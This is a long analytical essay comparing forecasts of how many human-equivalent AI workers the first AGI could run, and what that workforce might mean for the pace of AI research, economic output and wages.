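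Li and Bye count working hours and don't give a speed in tokens per second, so the last two rows assume 20, the slowest level at which Artificial Analysis originally tested agents. At 60 tokens per second, every converted figure in those rows would triple.

Converting Karnofsky's copies or Davidson's 3 trillion AGIs into tokens would require a guess about the model, because both men specified the FLOP/s each worker would need but not how much text it would produce. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough for 100 tokens per second from GPT-4 or one from GPT-6, as Davidson described those models.

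Converting Steinhardt's years of work into a rate requires assuming how long the work takes. If it takes 1.2 years, the longest training time he allowed, the rate is 12.5 million tokens per second. That equals the output of about 940,000 people at Dean's rate per person, or 7.5 million at Aschenbrenner's.

Amodei's "millions" is too vague for the table, but a footnote to his essay explains what he meant by speed. He wrote that a model can write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, that is 25 words per second, which is about 29 times the speed of an average typist but only 2.5 times the speed of thought that Dean assumed. A million of Amodei's instances would therefore equal 29 million typists, or 2.5 million people thinking at Dean's rate.

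### Five methods for the same forecast

Even a single group of forecasters can get very different answers by changing its method. A 2024 study estimated how many copies of the first AGI its owner could run, starting from three earlier estimates. It interpreted Davidson's work as implying 30 million to 3 trillion AGIs, Aschenbrenner's as implying 100,000 to 100 million (or billions once speed is included), and Amodei's fast instances as equivalent to hundreds of millions of people.

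For their own estimates, they mostly assumed that the owner would run the AGI on the chips that had trained it, and that training took 100 days. Epoch AI had projected that a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which implies chips delivering 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. To turn tokens into people, the authors used four rates:

- 13.33 tokens per second, from Davidson's remark in an interview that each copy would produce 10 words per second;
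- 5.28 tokens per second, from the average reading speed of 238 words a minute;
- 1.66 tokens per second, from Aschenbrenner;
- 1.16 tokens per second, from the average typing speed of 52 words a minute.

They used four methods to count the copies and a fifth to correct for the quality of each token.

| Method | Assumption about cost | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-3 | the cost of a token rises in proportion to the cost of training | 7,814 to 90,234 |
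| Fixed ratio, from GPT-4 | the same, with two estimates of GPT-4's active parameters | 51,800 to 5.9 million |
| Flat cost | a token costs the same as GPT-4's | 6.1 billion |
| Human brain | a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chip performance | a token costs 100 times as much as GPT-4's | 19.6 million to 750 million |
| Capabilities per token | an AI token does less work than a human one | divides the other results by 10 to 100,000 |

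The flat-cost result uses only the 13.33 rate, and the brain method doesn't use tokens at all.

The fixed-ratio method starts from GPT-3, whose training took 900 billion times as much computation as generating one token. If the same ratio holds for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, each token takes 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training chips can then run 7,814 copies at 13.33 tokens per second, or 90,234 at typing speed. A larger training run would give the same number of copies at each speed, because each token would require proportionally more computation.

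The paper calls this its least appealing method. In the formula from the section on training computers, the ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so a fixed ratio means that the 2030 model learns from the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. To use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on so little text, the model would need about 110,000 trillion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 on 50 times as much text as GPT-3. With that much text, the method would give 390,000 to 4.5 million copies.

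GPT-4's ratio gives higher counts because OpenAI trained the model on more text. The range is 51,800 to about 595,000 instances if all of the model's estimated 1.76 trillion parameters are active, and 518,000 to 5.9 million if only a tenth are. The study prints the two ratios 100 times too small, but the counts are correct.

The flat-cost method starts from an assumption about ChatGPT's traffic: 26 million daily users each receive 15 answers of 2,000 tokens, or 9 million tokens per second in total. At Davidson's rate, that is equivalent to 675,000 people. Training computation would grow about 9,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030. If each token still took the same amount of computation, the equivalent number of people would grow by the same factor, to 6.1 billion.

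This method has done reasonably well so far. Its figure for 2025 was 7.8 million people, or 104 million tokens per second, and Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's output that autumn at about twice that rate. But this comparison tests only one year of a forecast that covers five more, and a model that can do any professional's job may cost much more per token than GPT-5.

The chip method assumes a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4. The study put GPT-4's output at 256 tokens per second on each H100, so the larger model would produce only 2.56. Epoch AI had projected that a leading company might have 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Their combined output would match that of 19.6 million people at Davidson's rate, or 225 million at typing speed. If future chips reached 50% of their theoretical speed instead of 15%, the range would rise to 65 million to 750 million people.

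At Davidson's rate, the flat-cost result is about 310 times the lower chip result. The assumption that the model will be 100 times larger accounts for a factor of 100, and differences in hardware and method account for the remaining factor of about three.

The study concluded that the first AGIs would probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals. It also averaged every figure from the four methods across all years and got 2.8 billion, or 61 million after removing the ten highest and ten lowest. The 2.8 billion is not a useful forecast because nearly all of it comes from the flat-cost method's figures for the 2030s, when the assumed training runs are largest.

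They suggested multiplying the averages by 3 because AIs don't sleep, by 4 if four projects built AGI, and by 2 if the owner stopped training and used the training chips to run more copies. Together these factors raise 61 million to 1.5 billion. The factor of 2 applies only if a company divides its chips evenly between training and inference. If training used 10% of the chips, running copies on all the chips would give ten times as many as running them on the training chips alone.

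### Capabilities per token

All four counts treat an AI token as equal to a token of human thought. The study's fifth method replaces that assumption with a factor called "capabilities per token", which is how much work an AI token does relative to a human one. At 0.001, the AI needs 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, so the same chips support a thousandth as many human-equivalents.

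A correction factor of 0.001 reduces the chip method's estimate from 49.5 million people at reading speed to 49,500, the flat-cost method's from 6.1 billion to 6.1 million, and the GPT-4 figure from 131,000 to 130. The study's table correctly multiplies by this factor, but its printed formula divides by it, which would raise the counts 1,000-fold. The table also applies the correction to the brain method, which makes little sense because that method never counted tokens.

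If the first AGI reached human level by reasoning at great length, each AI worker would need more chips. Davidson expected the first AGI workforce to be smaller than the human one for this reason.

Token use on real tasks suggests which values are realistic. A person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That puts its capabilities per token between 0.02 and 0.19. The earlier translation example would score about 38 by the same measure. A value of 0.001 would mean that an AI uses 19 million tokens for each hour of human work. An AI might use that many on a task at the edge of its ability, but 0.001 is far too pessimistic for the software tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

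The value also depends on how fast people are assumed to think. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 6,000 tokens an hour, GPT-5's range on the same tasks would be 0.006 to 0.06. The final count doesn't change, because the lower human rate and the lower value cancel out. A forecaster who knows how many tokens an AI uses to do an hour of human work can therefore leave out both numbers.

### Which assumptions matter most?

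A worked example can show the effect of each assumption separately. Suppose a company has 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It uses half of them to run copies of its model, and those chips run at 10% of their peak speed. The model uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and needs 300,000 tokens to do an hour of human work. The company can then generate 250 million tokens per second, enough to match 3 million people working around the clock.

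Each row below varies one assumption between the lowest and highest values that forecasters have used or that figures in the earlier sections support, and keeps the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Number of workers | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pool, any date | 2 million H100-equivalents | 24,000 (devrandom) to 100 million (Dean, for the world) | 36,000 to 150 million | 4,200 |
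| Compute pool, end of 2025 | 2 million H100-equivalents | 305,000 (one training run) to 16 million (the world) | 460,000 to 24 million | 52 |
| Share used to run copies | 50% | 6% (Dean) to 100% (Li and Bye) | 360,000 to 6 million | 17 |
| FLOP per token | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ (devrandom) to 10¹⁴ (Davidson's GPT-6) | 12,000 to 8.6 million | 710 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 300,000 | 6,000 (Aschenbrenner) to 1 million (Denain and colleagues) | 900,000 to 150 million | 170 |
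| Hours per worker | 168 a week | 40 to 168 | 3 million to 12.6 million | 4.2 |
| Speed of each copy | human speed | 1 to 100 times human (Amodei) | 30,000 to 3 million | 100 |

The compute pool has the widest range, largely because the estimates are for different years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, forecasts of world capacity for dates three years apart would differ by a factor of 36. For estimates of the same date, it matters more whether the pool is one training cluster or the whole world's capacity.

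Authors who assume more chips often assume larger models too, as Davidson did for GPT-6, and the two assumptions partly cancel out. The table treats them as independent, so it exaggerates their effect on estimates like his. The flat-cost method gives billions of workers because it removes this offset.

Even for a single date, estimates can differ widely depending on whether the forecaster assumes a cheap or an expensive model, as Li and Bye's two results show. A forecaster who assumes the cheaper model must also assume that it can do fewer tasks.

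The number of tokens per hour of work has no such offset. Whether an hour of work takes 6,000 tokens or a million doesn't depend on the number of chips or the size of the model, so a disagreement about it changes the estimate by the same factor. This makes it the most important of these assumptions when comparing estimates of human-equivalents for the same year and a similar model.

Dean expected the leading company to use only 6% of its computing to run copies because it would have so much other work to do. At the end of 2027, he expected it to use 35% for research experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training runs and 13% for customers. If it used all of its chips to run copies, it could run about 17 million instead of 1 million.

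Assumptions about hours and speed are the easiest to count twice. Davidson's takeoff report gives an AI a factor of 3 over a person for longer hours, 2 for better motivation and 10 for faster thinking. Multiplying all three makes each AI worth 60 people. The 2024 study kept only the factor for hours. It left out motivation because odd habits, such as getting stuck on pointless side tasks, might cancel the gain, and it left out speed because dividing a company's total tokens by a human rate already accounts for it.

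The last row of the table counts copies and assumes that making them faster costs no output.

The gain from speed also differs by task. By 01.me's figures, the 6.8 million workers would match 68 million to 680 million people at writing code and documents, but not at operating desktop software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and their steps got slower as a task went on. The same workers could therefore equal fewer than 6.8 million people at desktop tasks.

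### From Aschenbrenner's figure to Epoch AI's

Large differences between two forecasts can also cancel each other. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers and Denain and colleagues' 7 million digital workers differ by a factor of about 14. Before rounding, Aschenbrenner's figure is 83 million, which makes the factor 12. Replacing his assumptions with theirs one by one gives these results:

| Change | Aschenbrenner | Denain and colleagues | Workers after the change |
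|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 83 million |
| Chips running copies, in H100-equivalents | 4.7 million | 480,000 | 8.5 million |
| Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | 30 | 460 | 132 million |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 6,000 | 340,000 | 2.3 million |
| Hours each worker supplies per day | 24 | 8 | 7 million |

Aschenbrenner assumed ten times as many chips for 2027 as OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. He also expected each chip to generate only a fifteenth as many tokens, because he based the cost of tokens on GPT-4 Turbo's price. These differences nearly cancel, so his forecast and Epoch AI's have similar token totals. Their counts differ mainly because of a 57-fold difference in tokens per hour of work. Epoch AI's shorter working day offsets part of that difference by tripling its count.

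If both forecasts used 340,000 tokens and a 24-hour day, Epoch AI's would be the higher one, at 2.3 million workers compared with about 1.5 million for Aschenbrenner's.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these choices have no single right answer, and the differences they cause disappear when forecasters state their units. Forecasters can define a worker as doing 40 hours a week or 168, and can count one copy running at 50 times human speed as one worker or 50. The right compute pool depends on the question. An estimate of how fast one company could automate its research should count that company's chips, while an estimate of the supply of labour should count the world's.

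Forecasters have fairly good evidence for the number of chips in past years. They may disagree more about future years, because Dean expected the number to grow 2.25-fold a year and Emberson measured growth of 3.3-fold. Two more years at Emberson's rate would take the world from 16 million chips to about 174 million by the end of 2027, compared with Dean's forecast of 100 million.

An accurate count of H100-equivalents can still give the wrong number of agents, because agent capacity has grown faster than arithmetic speed. By Li's figures, a forecast that used arithmetic speed as a proxy for agent capacity would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year, and by a factor of 3.1 after two years if both growth rates had continued.

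For open models, tests by Artificial Analysis can replace guesses about how many agents a chip supports. The tests now also measure output per dollar of hourly rent. Closed models are harder to estimate because their owners don't publish the models' size or design. In its article on a possible shortage, Epoch AI warned that little is known about how closed models differ from Kimi K2.6, the open model it used. OpenAI or Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how many agents it runs on how many chips.

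The assumption that matters most here, the number of tokens per hour of human work, also has the least evidence. To get a better figure than METR's software tasks can give, researchers would need to measure the tokens used on many kinds of work, including failed attempts, and weight each kind by how much of it people do. They could do this with existing models, but the cost per token of an AI that can do any professional's job will stay uncertain until someone builds one.

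## What would that many copies do to the pace of AI research?

Many forecasters estimated the number of copies because they wanted to know how fast AI could improve itself. If a model can do an AI researcher's job, its developer can run as many copies of that researcher as its chips allow. The next model would then arrive sooner, and it could do research too.

To get from a number of copies to a date, a forecaster must also estimate how much research the copies would do and how much progress that research would produce. Forecasters often measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At ten times that pace, a year's gains would take about five weeks.

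### The speed-ups that forecasters expected

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI takes over research gradually, so the speed-up grows as AI improves. He estimated about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of the world's mental work to being able to automate all of it in less than three years.

Aschenbrenner expected his 100 million automated researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That is a cautious forecast for so many researchers, since a company with 1,000 human researchers would be multiplying its staff by 100,000 for a tenfold gain in speed. He also expected the automated researchers to think ten times faster than people, which could produce the whole gain if nothing else slowed them down.

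The AI 2027 scenario also starts with a small speed-up. In March 2027, its 200,000 copies make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because they have automated coding but people still make many of the decisions about what to study. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model make progress 50 times faster. The number of copies has risen by only half, so most of the additional speed-up comes from better judgement and faster thinking.

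In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued from growth trends that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary by another writer, gives those trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability had fallen tenfold a year since 2022, and the hardware used to run models had grown 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI workers each year.

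The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't require AI to improve itself. The post introducing the paper says a century of progress in a decade would still be likely if computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly, provided AI could meaningfully substitute for human researchers. That would be a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. If so, the first systems able to automate AI development could lead to far more advanced ones within months, on the same chips.

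### The parallelisation penalty

A thousand researchers rarely make discoveries a thousand times faster than one. Some of them repeat each other's work, and others have to wait for a colleague's result. Forecasters often represent this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda):

**research input = Nᵏ, where N is the number of researchers and k = λ**

A million copies count as a million if λ is 1, as 1,000 if it is 0.5, and as about 16 if it is 0.2.

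The speed-up depends on how many researchers were already at work. At a λ of 0.5, a company's 1,000 human researchers count as 32 and a million copies of equal ability count as 1,000, so the copies would speed up progress about 32 times. At a λ of 0.2, they would speed it up only about four times.

Davidson's takeoff model used a λ of 0.7, at which a million copies count as about 16,000. The value was a judgement, since nobody had a large population of AI researchers to measure. Ramez Naam, a futurist who reviewed the evidence on the blog Noahpinion in October 2026, says an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, which is a λ of 1. He also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times faster. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, so additional researchers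 would make each other more productive.

Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain from 100,000 times as many researchers implies a λ of 0.2, before counting their faster thinking. His forecast would therefore hold even under a much larger penalty for working in parallel than Davidson's model assumed.

A company can avoid some of the penalty by running fewer copies at higher speed, because one copy working ten times faster needs no coordination. The next table shows the effect for the three ways of using 1,000 chips in Dean's forecast for AI 2027. Each value is the speed of a copy multiplied by the number of copies raised to the power λ, scaled so that the slowest setup equals 1.

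| Setup | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 copies at 230 tokens per second | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second | 0.07 | 1.4 | 8.9 |

If λ is 0.2, the company gets the most research from the setup with the fewest copies. The table leaves out communication delays between chips, which would slow the fastest setup most, and time spent waiting for experiments.

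A low λ makes the initial jump smaller, but it doesn't settle whether progress would keep accelerating. That also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A simple model is:

**growth rate of software efficiency = (research effort)ᵏ ÷ (software efficiency)ᵇ**

Here k is again λ, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.2 and b at 0.1, this doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%, and each further doubling raises it again. With λ at 0.7 and b at 1, the growth rate falls.

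When growth is steady, the ratio of λ to b equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so the ratio was above 1 and progress would accelerate once AI did the research. Their estimate already accounts for additional researchers being less productive, because the past growth rates include that loss. But it assumes that the loss follows the same rule when the number of researchers jumps from thousands to millions.

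### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks a constant λ is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity within ten minutes. It can't do so however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. A constant λ implies that a large enough staff could.

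He proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of two quantities, the number of researchers and the equipment they have, or the amount of research that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls the second parallelisation technology, and software for managing teams of agents is an example. Once a company reaches the limit of its methods, adding researchers achieves nothing until those methods improve.

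AI research has such ceilings for two reasons. First, training runs and many experiments consist of steps that depend on earlier steps, so more chips can run more experiments in parallel but can't finish any one of them instantly. Second, researchers have to choose different directions and learn from each other's results. A company couldn't avoid this by trying every possible model. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store.

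The effect on timelines depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion stand.
- If it improves faster than AI technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

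Trammell does not estimate which case is most likely. He expects automated research to produce a technological explosion and argues only that the ceilings could delay it. AI researchers may coordinate better than people, since new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows. That could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once, and the population could eventually outgrow it.

He also points out that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones, though developers should eventually be able to make them more varied.

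### What experiments with groups of agents have found

Small experiments support the concern about identical copies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (February 2026) had groups of identical agents vote on answers to seven kinds of task, using three different models. Accuracy rose at first, but the gain from each additional agent soon fell almost to zero. Groups with more varied agents kept improving.

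*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a group often improves performance up to a peak, then reduces it as agents repeat each other or introduce conflicting arguments. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27% when the group grew from one agent to eight. The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents would use about 100 times as many tokens, and a company could not organise a million copies that way.

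*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. It standardised tools, prompts and computing budgets so that teams could not win just by doing more work. Teamwork helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Teams had extra work on tasks that needed many tools, and errors spread more easily when no central agent checked the results.

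*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a way to compare such results by estimating how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. Researchers can use its formula to predict from a small trial whether this number will keep growing with the group or reach a ceiling. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether ten agents were better than one, partly because they had no common measure.

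Naam concludes from experiments with larger teams that adding agents does more to speed up work than to solve harder problems. He thinks the best evidence points to returns that are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain, so going from one agent to a billion brings only nine times the gain of going from one to ten. He argues that returns this weak could not sustain an intelligence explosion if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

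He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the two are related by a power law, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. The true relationship may be stronger. Agents spend most of their tokens rereading old text, so their work may have grown less than their token use. If it grew only tenfold, the exponent would be 0.2. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments while the agents made each one more useful.

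The experiments with small groups are also limited as evidence about research, because most of them test whether a group answers one question better than a single agent does. A research programme contains thousands of questions, and agents can work on different ones without agreeing on anything. The penalty could therefore be mild until the agents run out of separate questions worth asking. Nobody knows how many such questions AI research has at any one time.

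### Evidence that large groups achieve more

The best-known success came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. The agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or about as many hours as 420 people work in a year. The result shows that a developer can use a very large group of agents to solve a very difficult problem. But estimating λ would require a comparison with smaller groups because, as Naam notes, the size of a group doesn't show what each additional agent contributed.

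Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) argues for expecting more from such groups. In the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has said that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. In June 2025 he compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because they worked alone.

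This weakens some of the experimental evidence. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, before Brown's comparison, so its trouble with groups of eight may be weak evidence about models trained to cooperate. Large groups can also divide up a task too long for one agent's context. But Understanding AI warns that these groups may be prone to groupthink, and training agents to cooperate doesn't necessarily make their ideas more varied.

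Trammell suggests a direct test in which researchers give groups of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would separate the effort lost to coordination from the tendency of later improvements to be harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence, which they consider weaker on both sides than most people realise.

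### Researchers need chips for experiments

A company's AI researchers also compete with their own experiments for chips. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 and to use 35% of them for experiments, or about six for each of its million copies. OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, or about 435 per person if 2,000 people shared them. Because Dean's copies also think 50 times faster than people, they would have about 3,600 times less computing power than those people for each hour of human-speed thought.

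How much this shortage matters depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally at first, and a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. Its research output rises 266-fold if the elasticity is 2 and 32-fold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output can't more than double, however many researchers the company adds.

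Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A fixed supply of chips can serve many more researchers if they can test an idea on a small model and trust the result. If they have to test it near full size, experiments need more computing with each generation of models.

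In Dean's plan, the company uses about six times as much computing for experiments as for copies. If it divides its chips well, this suggests that Dean expected experiments to matter about six times as much. In the simplest formula with that property, multiplying the copies by 1,000 without adding chips for experiments makes research only 2.7 times faster. This estimate is inferred from his percentages and leaves out the company's other uses of computing.

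Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion reply that automated researchers would make better use of the chips. Aschenbrenner thought they could catch mistakes before starting an experiment, learn more from small tests and spend far longer than people do deciding which experiments to run. All of this could plausibly save computing power, but nobody has shown that it could make up for a shortage as large as the one in Dean's plan.

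Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the main stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern continues, a company with a fixed supply of chips will eventually have better algorithms than it can fully use. This counts against the claim that AI could become far more advanced within months on the same hardware. Eth and Davidson treat the limit on experiments and the time needed to train each new generation as the two main obstacles to their forecast.

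### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
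- A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points to a model.
- The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

They compare this threshold with a 2026 estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had little proven benefit. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and research speeds up by less than engineers' productivity does.

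The authors concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model has risen tenfold a year. Using that figure, if research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. So their calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, even before allowing for further improvement.

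Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the main figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a gap of less than a factor of two. Both say better data could change their conclusions.

A second method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* depends directly on how much a company spends on running AI researchers. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain in ECI is worth about as much as 16–35% more copies. If a company divides its research budget well, the effect on total research equals that 16–35% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on copies. Copies would have to take up about half of the budget to reach the 15% threshold even at the top of the range, and all of it at the bottom.

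OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown and probably small, so these agents may still use far less than half of the company's research computing.

A feedback loop can also accelerate progress for a while and then weaken. If software already uses chips at 50% of their potential, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI might also improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

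### What the positions imply for timelines

The penalty affects the dates less if the number of AI researchers grows quickly. The table shows how long a tenfold speed-up would take, starting when AI does as much research as people do. The first column of times uses the 25-fold annual growth from the trends in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. The last column uses only the 2.5-fold growth in hardware.

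| λ | Increase in research effort needed | Time at 25-fold growth a year | Time at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 27-fold | 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 1.4 years | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion-fold | 7 years | 25 years |

These times assume that ideas don't get harder to find, that experiments have enough chips and that λ stays constant. They also leave out gains in each copy's ability and speed, which would make the speed-ups come sooner. At 25-fold growth, even a λ of 0.2 would delay a tenfold speed-up by only about three years compared with no penalty. A forecaster who thinks a speed-up is decades away therefore has to expect slower growth in the number of copies, a firm limit on experiments or a ceiling like Trammell's.

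Naam expects rapid progress to continue without an explosion, at least until agents can make major conceptual discoveries or divide up hard problems much better. Eth and Davidson think full automation could lead to dramatically better systems in months. The two forecasts could look the same until AI does most of the research, because people limit the pace until then.

In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. All three could be good estimates, because an AI could build its successor on its own and still take as long as people do now.

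## What would that many copies do to output, wages and jobs?

The economic effect of a large AI workforce depends mainly on how much of people's work it can do. If AI can do every job, each human-equivalent adds one worker to the labour force. But if people still have to do some of the tasks, extra copies soon add very little to output.

### If AI can do every job

Economists often calculate an economy's output from its labour and its capital, such as buildings and machines:

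**output = technology × labour⁰·⁶ × capital⁰·⁴**

Here 0.6 is workers' share of national income and 0.4 is the share that goes to the owners of capital. Doubling labour without adding capital raises output by only about 52% (2⁰·⁶ ≈ 1.52), because twice as many workers have to share the same buildings and machines. Each extra worker also contributes less, and in a competitive market wages fall to match.

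| Total labour, people and AI | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 0.16 |

If capital grew as fast as labour, output would rise 2-, 10- or 100-fold and wages would stay the same.

Li and Bye's frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees. If they all worked in the United States, which has about 165 million workers, and each hour of their work was worth as much as an average American's, US output would rise by 45% to 170% with capital held fixed. These figures assume that agents can fully substitute for workers. They aren't a forecast, because today's agents can't do most American jobs.

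Factories can also make chips much faster than the human population grows. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether this could push the growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times what is normal in rich countries. One of its arguments doesn't depend on new technology. An economy saves part of its output and spends it on AI workers and the capital they use. Those workers produce more output, part of which pays for still more AI workers.

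In this model the growth rate depends on how much the economy saves and what an AI worker costs to build. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of an H100 and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by about 30% a year. Their formula also gives the growth rate for more expensive workers:

| Cost of one AI worker | Assumption | Growth per year at 20% saving |
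|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 30% |
| $115,000 | the same, plus a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| $150,000 | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu left robots out of their estimate, although they mentioned that an industrial robot typically costs $100,000. They expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost in the last row to $15,000 in about eight years. They also ignored depreciation. If AI workers and machines lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to grow as fast.

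Estimating the cost per worker from tokens gives a figure close to the growth model's. In the worked example from the section comparing the estimates, a million H100-equivalents matched 3 million people working around the clock. At $30,000 per chip, that is $10,000 per worker. But the token figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, while the growth model assumes workers who can do every task.

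The model also requires far more investment in AI than countries make today. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, so an economy that saves 20% would spend 14% of its output on them. By Epoch AI's count, US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

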